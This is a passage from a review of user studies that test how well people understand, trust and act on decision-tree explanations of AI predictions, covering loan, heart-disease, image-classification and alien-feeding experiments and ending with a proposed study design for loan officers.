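| Judge whether a feature affects the outcome for someone | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Say what someone could do to change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

The volunteers were also more confident with the ontology-based trees and rated them easier to understand. Larger trees led to more errors and longer times with both methods, and the ontology's advantage did not depend on tree size. Using the ontology lowered fidelity slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

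The researchers' ontology for the small loan tree had no concept for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded left both out and put gender in the first split. An applicant whom the network refused because of her credit history could not learn this from the tree, and might conclude that her gender was the reason. A tree can mislead in this way even when its fidelity is high, so credit history would need the same test as postcode did in the earlier example.

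As in the diabetes study, the correct answers came from the tree. When volunteers suggested what a refused applicant could do to get the loan, the researchers checked whether the suggestions would change the tree's decision, but not whether they would change the network's. The gain in accuracy on this task was also significant only for loans. The analysis accounted for differences between people but not between trees, and all the comparisons rest on six pairs of trees. A different ontology or dataset could give a different result.

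### A pilot study about the model itself

The pilot study in *LIMETREE* asked eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning, how an opaque model would behave. They saw an image in three parts, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. An image-recognition network had classified the image, and the researchers explained six of its classes, two for each object. LIME gave a separate explanation for each class, with a weight for every part of the image. LIMEtree gave a single tree of depth 3 that covered all six classes.

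The participants then answered six questions, such as whether the presence of the cat raised, lowered or did not change the network's confidence that the image contained a dog. They got 25% more answers right with the tree than with LIME, whichever they saw first. Before seeing any explanation, they had answered similar questions by intuition. Those answers had little in common with their later ones, so they were probably using the explanations.

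Yet every participant found the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. This may be because a full tree for this task has eight leaves with six probabilities each, or 48 numbers, whereas LIME gives 18 weights. The researchers had expected the difficulty, since they designed LIMEtree for an interactive program that would answer people's questions from the tree. In the pilot, people had to find the answers themselves.

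The small number of parts favoured the tree. With only three, a full tree of depth 3 copies the network exactly, so a careful reader could predict the network without error. The 25% difference is only suggestive because the study had eight participants, but larger studies have also found that people's opinions of an explanation poorly predict how well they use it.

### Heart disease risk in sentences

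*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that turned trees into sentences about the risk of coronary heart disease. The researchers fitted the trees directly to patient records, so there was no opaque model to explain, but the study is relevant because it compared what people felt they understood with what they got right. The participants were 49 online workers, not patients, and about four fifths of them were 30 or younger.

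Some explanations gave only the rule that applied to one patient. Others listed every rule in the tree that led to "high risk" and showed which one applied. For both kinds, the researchers used a small tree with 6 leaves and a larger one with 9 or 10. After each explanation, participants marked the features that were important in the model and rated how much they agreed that they now understood how the model would behave for another patient.

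| Explanation | Rated understanding (0 to 1) | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One rule from a small tree | 0.71 | 7% |
| One rule from a larger tree | 0.67 | 13% |
| All high-risk rules from a small tree | 0.72 | 19% |
| All high-risk rules from a larger tree | 0.74 | 30% |

Errors rose fourfold from the first row to the last, but the ratings hardly changed, and none of the differences between ratings was significant. The ratings also concerned participants' ability to predict the model's output for another patient, which the study never tested. When the researchers grouped participants by their ratings, 38 of the 49 were in groups that rated the full list of rules as the most understandable and complete, although every group made more errors with it.

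Some of these errors may result from the scoring. For the full lists, the right answer was every feature in the tree, so someone who selected only the features in the patient's own rule lost marks. Selecting only those features would be a reasonable answer if the question were what mattered for this patient.

The phrase "even if" caused more trouble. The researchers used it for conditions that seemed to suggest the opposite prediction, and nearly half or more of the participants left those features out. In the paper's worked example, a patient is at high risk because his weight is unhealthy and he drinks a lot, even if he is not a heavy smoker and his cholesterol is not high. The same tree predicts high risk for all heavy smokers and for everyone else with high cholesterol, so this patient's prediction would be the same whatever his smoking and cholesterol. Both conditions are therefore redundant,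 as Izza and colleagues define the term. If the trees in the study had the same structure, people who ignored the "even if" conditions had understood the prediction correctly but lost marks.

### Reading too much into an explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Of the 200 people they recruited in the UK, 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The model was a decision tree for 99 participants and a logistic regression for the other 101. Neither model was a surrogate. The researchers chose readable models so that every explanation would be exactly right and any misunderstanding would come from the reader.

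The models predicted the risk of a disease from seven features, though the tree used only three of them. Each participant saw four explanations:

- the model itself, as a tree diagram or a formula;
- a chart of how important each feature was overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features;
- a counterfactual, which gave the smallest change that would have altered the prediction.

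For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first as true or false. For instance, the importance chart showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because importance scores do not indicate whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

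| Explanation | Right about what it shows |
|---|---|
| Map of two features | 85% |
| Importance chart | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the second statement. Even for the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not tell, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The map and the chart were the easiest to understand and among the most likely to mislead. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who saw that the explanation didn't support one. Some participants may have been reluctant to choose "cannot infer", so these results may understate how much they understood.

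Participants recognised the limits of the explanations less often when the model was a tree than when it was a logistic regression, a modest but significant difference. The tree diagram also did poorly as an explanation for people without training, since the 50% in the last row covers both the diagram and the formula.

Readers can also over-interpret a surrogate tree by assuming that whatever is true of the tree is true of the model. The most tempting mistake is to conclude that the model ignores any feature the tree leaves out. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study seem to have done this despite a warning, so a general warning next to a surrogate tree may not be enough. Stating specific gaps, such as "the model also uses age, which this tree does not show", would probably help more.

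### Advice that is sometimes wrong

*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Thirty participants steered a simulated self-driving car through a city of seven by seven blocks, with roadblocks that moved between tasks. At every junction, an AI agent recommended a direction and explained it with a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree with the relevant path marked.

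About 30% of the time, the agent recommended the opposite of the best direction. In those cases, its explanation contained a sign that the advice was wrong, such as a reference to the weather, which participants had learned to look for. The researchers wrote and drew all the explanations by hand and did not fit the trees to any model. Each participant completed two practice tasks and then nine more tasks, and the type of explanation stayed the same within each task.

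Participants liked the sentences best and the trees least, and took longest to decide with the trees. They accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with highlighted images, and the trees did not differ significantly from either. But people with trees made the fewest consecutive mistakes relative to their total mistakes. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier for people to see why the last decision was wrong and correct their understanding of the agent. Or people may have taken more care because the trees were slower to read.

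A second study with 60 people compared ways of choosing the type of explanation for each person. Participants accepted more wrong advice when the program chose based only on their preferences than when it also took their mistakes into account. People's preferences were again an unreliable guide to what helped them.

In this study, a bad recommendation came with an odd feature that participants could look for. Wrong advice would be much harder to spot with a real surrogate tree, because the tree copies the model's mistakes and gives a wrong prediction a rule that looks as sensible as any other. To reject the prediction, the reader needs knowledge from outside the tree, as the physician had in the diabetes study.

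### What the studies measured

The studies differ in where their trees came from and in what counted as a right answer.

| Study | People | Origin of the tree | A right answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Presented as describing a nearly perfect AI | The wine's category |
| Bastani and colleagues | 46 | Fitted to a random forest and a controller | The tree |
| Confalonieri and colleagues | 63 | Fitted to two neural networks | The tree |
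| *LIMETREE* | 8 | Fitted to a neural network | The network |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | 49 | Fitted to patient records | The features in the explanation |
| Xuan and colleagues | 200 | Was the model itself | What the explanation did or did not settle |
| Silva and colleagues | 30 in the first study | Drawn by hand | The best route |

Only three of the seven studies used a tree fitted to an opaque model. Two of these tested how well people follow the tree, the easiest outcome to measure. Only the wine experiment examined how trust varies with the tree's depth, and it measured trust through ratings. It also couldn't separate predicting the AI from classifying wine, because the AI was nearly always right and so the two tasks had nearly the same answers. The eight people in the pilot study were the only ones who had to predict an opaque model that could be wrong.

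None of the seven studies tested whether a surrogate tree helps people decide when to follow an opaque model's advice, which is what a loan officer or a doctor would need it for. Such a test would need a model that makes real mistakes, trees of several depths with known fidelity, and a comparison group that sees the model's advice without a tree. Researchers should score the results against both the model's predictions and the true outcomes, because people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

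## Using a tree as the AI system in a study

When researchers use a decision tree as the AI in an experiment, they hope the results will also hold for opaque systems. The tree's value as a stand-in depends on how well it represents the systems people encounter. Its fidelity can't be measured because it doesn't approximate another model.

### Explanations read off a tree's routes

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami ran an early experiment of this kind in 2009. They tested several kinds of answer that a program can take from a tree's routes. For the applicant who earns 42,000 and owes 55,000, the bank's depth-2 tree would give these:

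- *Why did the AI refuse her?* Her income is above 30,000 and her debt is above 40,000, which are the conditions on her route.
- *Why did it not accept her?* The nearest route to "will repay" requires a debt of at most 40,000, and she owes more.
- *How could she get a loan?* The program lists the conditions on every route that ends in "will repay".
- *What if she owed 35,000?* The program sends the changed application down the tree and reports that she would get the loan.

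Participants saw inputs with the neutral labels A, B and C and outputs labelled a and b. They studied examples and then took a separate test. According to the summary in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people who got "why" answers did consistently better on several measures, while "what if" answers were no better than no explanation.

A counterfactual is a change to the input that would produce a desired prediction, whereas a "what if" answer gives the prediction after a chosen change. For a tree, a program can find the smallest such change exactly. For each leaf with the desired prediction, it moves every feature outside the leaf's range to the nearest edge of that range and adds up the changes, then picks the leaf with the smallest total. To reach "will repay" on the low-income side, the applicant would have to earn 12,000 less and owe 50,000 less. On the high-income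 side she only has to owe 15,000 less, so that is her counterfactual. For a neural network, a program has to search for a change that flips the output, and it may miss the smallest one.

### Loan applicants and the changes they prefer

Choudhury and colleagues used this property to study which changes people would rather make. They invented 100,000 loan applications, trained the tree on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For each refused application, they collected 15 options from 15 different accepting leaves and dropped implausible ones, such as a lower income. They measured how far an option lies from the original application as

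distance = sum over all features of weight × (size of the change / range of the feature)

If every weight is 1, this is the standard measure in research on counterfactuals, which assumes that all features are equally hard to change.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers chose between two options in each of 20 cases. One option was closer by the standard measure, and the other by weights the researchers had picked. The workers chose the second option only 36% of the time. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the researchers' weights and with one another.

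In the main study, 41 people completed two video interviews of about an hour each. In the first interview, each person chose between 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used the choices to estimate personal weights. Their method gives each feature *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and assumes that a person would rather change feature *i* than feature *j* with probability

e^β*ᵢ* / (e^β*ᵢ* + e^β*ⱼ*)

If the loan amount has a strength of 1 and education has 0, the person would rather change the loan amount 73% of the time. A feature with a high strength gets a low weight.

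The second interview had 34 new cases. In 15 of them, people chose between an option that was closer under their own weights and one that was closer by the standard measure. On average, they picked the one closer under their own weights 80.2% of the time. In another nine cases, the interviewer increased the suggested change until the person gave up on it. One participant would not aim for a credit score above 780, because it would take years of on-time payments. In the last ten, people were equally happy with round and exact figures.

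The researchers combined the limits and the weights into a model of how people choose. It predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable, or 84%. With so few choices, the true figure could be from about 68% to 93%. They had also developed the model from the same participants' answers.

The main finding hardly depends on the AI being a tree, because people compared two lists of changes and would probably have found a master's degree just as hard to get if the lists had come from a neural network. But an opaque model with hundreds of features could produce options that change thirty of them slightly, and a study with five features cannot show how people would weigh such options.

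The paper doesn't give enough detail to rebuild the tree. It omits the depth, leaf count and split criterion, though fifteen accepting leaves and at least one refusing leaf imply a depth of 4 or more. The main text says the training labels came from several sets of threshold rules, but the appendix describes a weighted score, with loans going to the top half of applicants. One part of that score is income divided by the loan amount, rescaled so that the highest ratio in the data becomes 1. A typical applicant, who earns $42,000 and wants about $25,000, has a ratio below 2, but among 100,000 random applicants a few will have ratios above 200. After rescaling, the typical applicant would get less than 0.01, and income and loan size would barely affect most decisions. Participants nevertheless discussed options that changed both, so the published method probably leaves out a step.

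### Feeding aliens

Kuhl and colleagues built a game in which the AI is a regression tree. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves of each of five plants, without knowing which plants matter. The tree predicts how the pack will grow or shrink. After every second round, players see their last two meals, and some also see a counterfactual showing which meal would have worked better.

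In the first experiment comparing players with and without counterfactuals, growth rose with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The second experiment was easier because plant 5 no longer mattered. The researchers recruited 45 people for each experiment and analysed data from 39 in the first and 43 in the second. In the first, every player without counterfactuals had the minimum pack size of two in the last of 12 rounds, while players with counterfactuals improved steadily. In the second, some players learned without help, but those with counterfactuals still did much better. All the players with counterfactuals identified plant 2 as relevant, compared with 57% of the others.

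The researchers chose depth limits of 7 and 5 by checking how well the trees predicted growth on test data. They also checked that each tree offered no counterfactual for a perfect meal. An overfitted tree can split on a plant that does not matter, and its counterfactuals would then mislead players. The players would seem to learn poorly because of a fault in the AI.

The chosen trees had an R² of 0.893 and 0.888. A tree that matched each rule exactly would have fitted within its depth limit, because the easier rule needs two questions about plant 4 and three about plant 2, and the harder rule needs one more, about plant 5. The trees may have fallen short because of CART's greedy splits or the artificial cases the researchers added to balance the data. A researcher can find every such error in trees this small by reading the leaves, of which the easier version has at most 32.

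In a companion experiment, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*) compared two kinds of counterfactual. Half the players saw the closest meal that would have done better. The others saw the closest better meal in the tree's training data, which researchers often consider more plausible. The researchers expected the plausible meals to help more, but the first group ended with larger packs. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds. The analysis covers 74 of the 100 people recruited, because the rest failed attention or data-quality checks. The two groups rated the explanations about equally.

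This tree's depth limit of 4 was too low for it to represent its rule. Growth rose with plant 2 if the meal had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. With fewer than four leaves of plant 5, the tree needs three splits to establish that plant 4 makes up for it, which leaves one split for plant 2. The steady rise then becomes a single step, and players who added one leaf at a time could see no effect until they crossed it.

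Kuhl and colleagues attribute the difference from Lim's results to their game, which had a clear goal and let people act on each explanation immediately. The two experiments also gave people different information, since a "what if" answer does not tell them which change to try. Both studies used trees, so the type of model does not explain the difference.

### Trees as an answer key

Researchers also use trees to test explanation methods without participants. If they know why a model made a prediction, they can check whether a method finds the right reason. *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) applied this idea to two measures of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Both measures compare an input's explanation with the explanations of altered copies of that input. One takes the largest difference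 and the other the average, so 0 means perfectly stable.

The researchers trained a tree on 50,000 artificial images of squares, crosses and circles. Each split tests one pixel. They defined a pixel's importance for an image as the change in Gini impurity at the splits that test that pixel on the image's path through the tree. The tree's explanations scored a perfect 0 on both measures. The researchers then replaced the explanations with random noise, which they expected to score 1. The noise scored 0.011 and 0.010, and they concluded that both measures are unreliable.

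The failure on noise is convincing, although the published formulas have no upper limit, so it is unclear why 1 should be the correct value. The success with the tree means little, because a measure that gives about 0 to everything would also pass. A correct explanation of a tree doesn't have to be stable, either. If two applicants both earn 42,000 but one owes 39,999 and the other 40,001, the tree gives them opposite predictions, so an accurate explanation has to differ between them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues themselves say that such a test can only rule measures out, since a measure that works on a simple case may fail on a real one.

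Their tree had 64,337 nodes and a depth of 3,064, with about one leaf for every 1.5 training images. It is too large for a person to read, though a program can trace its routes. With a shallow tree, it is easier to see whether an explanation is correct. The bank's tree uses only income and debt, so any method that gives weight to age or postcode is wrong. Which features an explanation should credit still depends on the question. Both income and debt are on the refused applicant's route, and a score based on Gini impurity would normally credit both, but her debt alone guarantees the refusal.

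### Linear, opaque and scripted alternatives

A linear model also gives exact explanations, and it can use dozens of weak features and responds smoothly to changes in them. If the refused applicant cuts her debt from 55,000 to 41,000, the tree's prediction stays the same, while a linear model's score improves with every repayment. A study of whether people persist with advice that helps them gradually could therefore get different results from the two models. However, a linear model can't represent a debt limit that depends on income unless the researcher adds a feature for it.

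A tree's mistakes also differ from an opaque model's. Everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction, so a participant who notices that the tree rejects too many high earners with large debts can overrule it for that group every time. An opaque model's mistakes may follow no pattern that a person could learn. A tree trained on invented labels may also make almost no mistakes. At 99.15% accuracy, about 84% of participants who each saw 20 random applications would never see a wrong prediction, so researchers couldn't study when those participants reject bad advice.

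Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with real data in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The researchers wanted an AI about as accurate as people, who had scored just under 70% in a preliminary test, but simple models scored above 95%. The researchers therefore scripted the AI to be right in 11 of 15 cases and worked out explanations backwards from its answers. In a second round, they used a linear model that they had weakened to the same accuracy, with explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features.

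The study paired the scripted AI with highlighted data or no explanation, and the linear model with text or a bar chart. Compared with no explanation, people spent about twice as long on their final decision with highlighting and roughly three to four times as long with text or a chart. The format probably explains most of this difference, but the AI changed with it, so the design cannot separate their effects.

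Scripting gives researchers complete control, including over things that no model has computed. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 people to make parole decisions with and without an AI. The AI's recommendations followed a balanced script, and the charts that supposedly showed its bias were randomly generated. When people saw these charts, their decisions were significantly less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. This shows that a warning about bias can affect decisions, but not whether people could use a real measurement of a model's bias.

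Kuhl and colleagues accept that scripted explanations are more consistent, but argue that only explanations from a working model can show whether such explanations help. Real methods sometimes produce unhelpful explanations, which a script leaves out unless the researcher writes them in.

| AI in the study | Explanations | Mistakes | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow tree | Exact | Real, grouped by leaf | Smooth responses and many weak features |
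| Linear model | Exact | Real, often where features interact | Rules that depend on combinations of features |
| Opaque model | Usually approximate | Real | Certainty about which explanations are right |
| Scripted outputs | Whatever the researchers write | Whatever the researchers choose | Any link to a working model |

A tree or a linear model suits studies of how people use correct explanations. A study of whether explanations help people work with a particular opaque system has to use that system. Scripts are most useful for studying wording and layout.

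### When a finding carries over

A finding is more likely to apply to opaque systems if it is about people rather than what the explanation reveals. In Spillner and colleagues' second round, 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention check missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. The researchers admit they hid it too well, but people who skim the explanations of a linear model will probably skim those of a neural network. The finding that people differ in which changes they find hard should also apply to opaque systems.

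Findings are less secure when they depend on the explanation being right. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which 1,150 online participants saw explanations of an image classifier's decisions on a few training images, then predicted its output for new ones. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse, which suggests that a wrong explanation can do more harm than none.

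When the tree is the AI, the explanation always matches it (*f* = 1), so the study measures only how well people apply the explanation. When the AI is an opaque model, the explanation may not always match it, and the earlier formula for how often readers predict a two-class model correctly gives a rough estimate of how much this reduces the benefit. Suppose people predict the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 95% with an exact one. If the explanation matches the opaque model in 90% of cases, the 95% falls to 86%, and the gain shrinks from 15 points to 6.

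One advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone who can run an opaque model can check with one query that a suggested change flips its prediction. They can't easily check that it is the smallest such change, or that a list of important features is correct. The advantage of the closest counterfactuals in the alien game may not carry over to other models, though. Changes in the game were made in whole leaves of five plants, so every change was visible. Kuhl and colleagues note that for some models the closest change is too slight for a person to notice, as when a few altered pixels change how a network classifies a photograph.

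### A design for one study

Suppose the bank wants to know whether naming the decisive feature helps loan officers reject wrong predictions, and whether the benefit survives when the explanation is only approximate. It trains a shallow tree and an opaque model on real past loans, so that both make natural mistakes. It then picks 24 other loans on which the two models agree, 18 of them right and 6 wrong, and assigns the officers to four groups:

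1. One group sees only the prediction.
2. One also sees the feature or features that guarantee the tree's prediction, such as "because of the debt".
3. One sees the same sentence, but with the feature that LIME ranks highest when the bank runs it on the tree.
4. One sees the feature that LIME ranks highest for the opaque model.

Each officer decides before seeing the prediction and again afterwards, as in Spillner and colleagues' study, so the bank can count changes of mind. Comparing groups 1 and 2 shows how much an exact explanation helps, and comparing groups 2 and 3 shows how much is lost by approximating it. The bank can also count how often LIME names the wrong feature, because it knows the right answer for the tree. If group 4 does about as well as group 3, the tree was a fair stand-in for this question. Loans that both models get wrong may be unusually misleading, so the bank should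 not use the results to predict everyday performance.

Suppose officers reject 40% of wrong predictions without an explanation, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% with one, at the 5% significance level. If all answers were independent, it would need about 170 answers to wrong predictions in each group. But one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each officer judges six wrong predictions and the correlation between one officer's answers is 0.2, the bank needs 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2 times as many answers, or 340 per group, which takes 57 officers.

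The published studies show which details go missing. Choudhury and colleagues omit the size of the tree. Both papers on the alien game say that a regression tree used the Gini splitting rule, which works only for classes, so the program probably minimised squared error, scikit-learn's default for regression. For the imagined study, the bank could report the following:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
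| Split criterion | Gini impurity, for two classes |
| Depth and leaves | Depth limit of 3, chosen by cross-validation; 8 leaves, each with at least 40 training loans |
| Data | 800 past loans with real outcomes, 600 for training and 200 for testing; four features |
| Accuracy | 75% on the test loans, against 50% for a tree with one leaf; 75% on the 24 loans shown |
| Explanations | How the bank computed them, and how often LIME named a wrong feature |
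| Participants | How many took part, how many the bank excluded, and why |
| What participants heard | The exact wording, such as "an AI that is right about three times in four" |

The table should include the wording used to describe the AI to participants, because it can change the results. Participants who hear only "an AI" may imagine something far more complicated than a tree with eight leaves, and the students in the wine experiment heard that their AI was nearly perfect. The bank should also print the tree, which at depth 3 takes up less space than the table.
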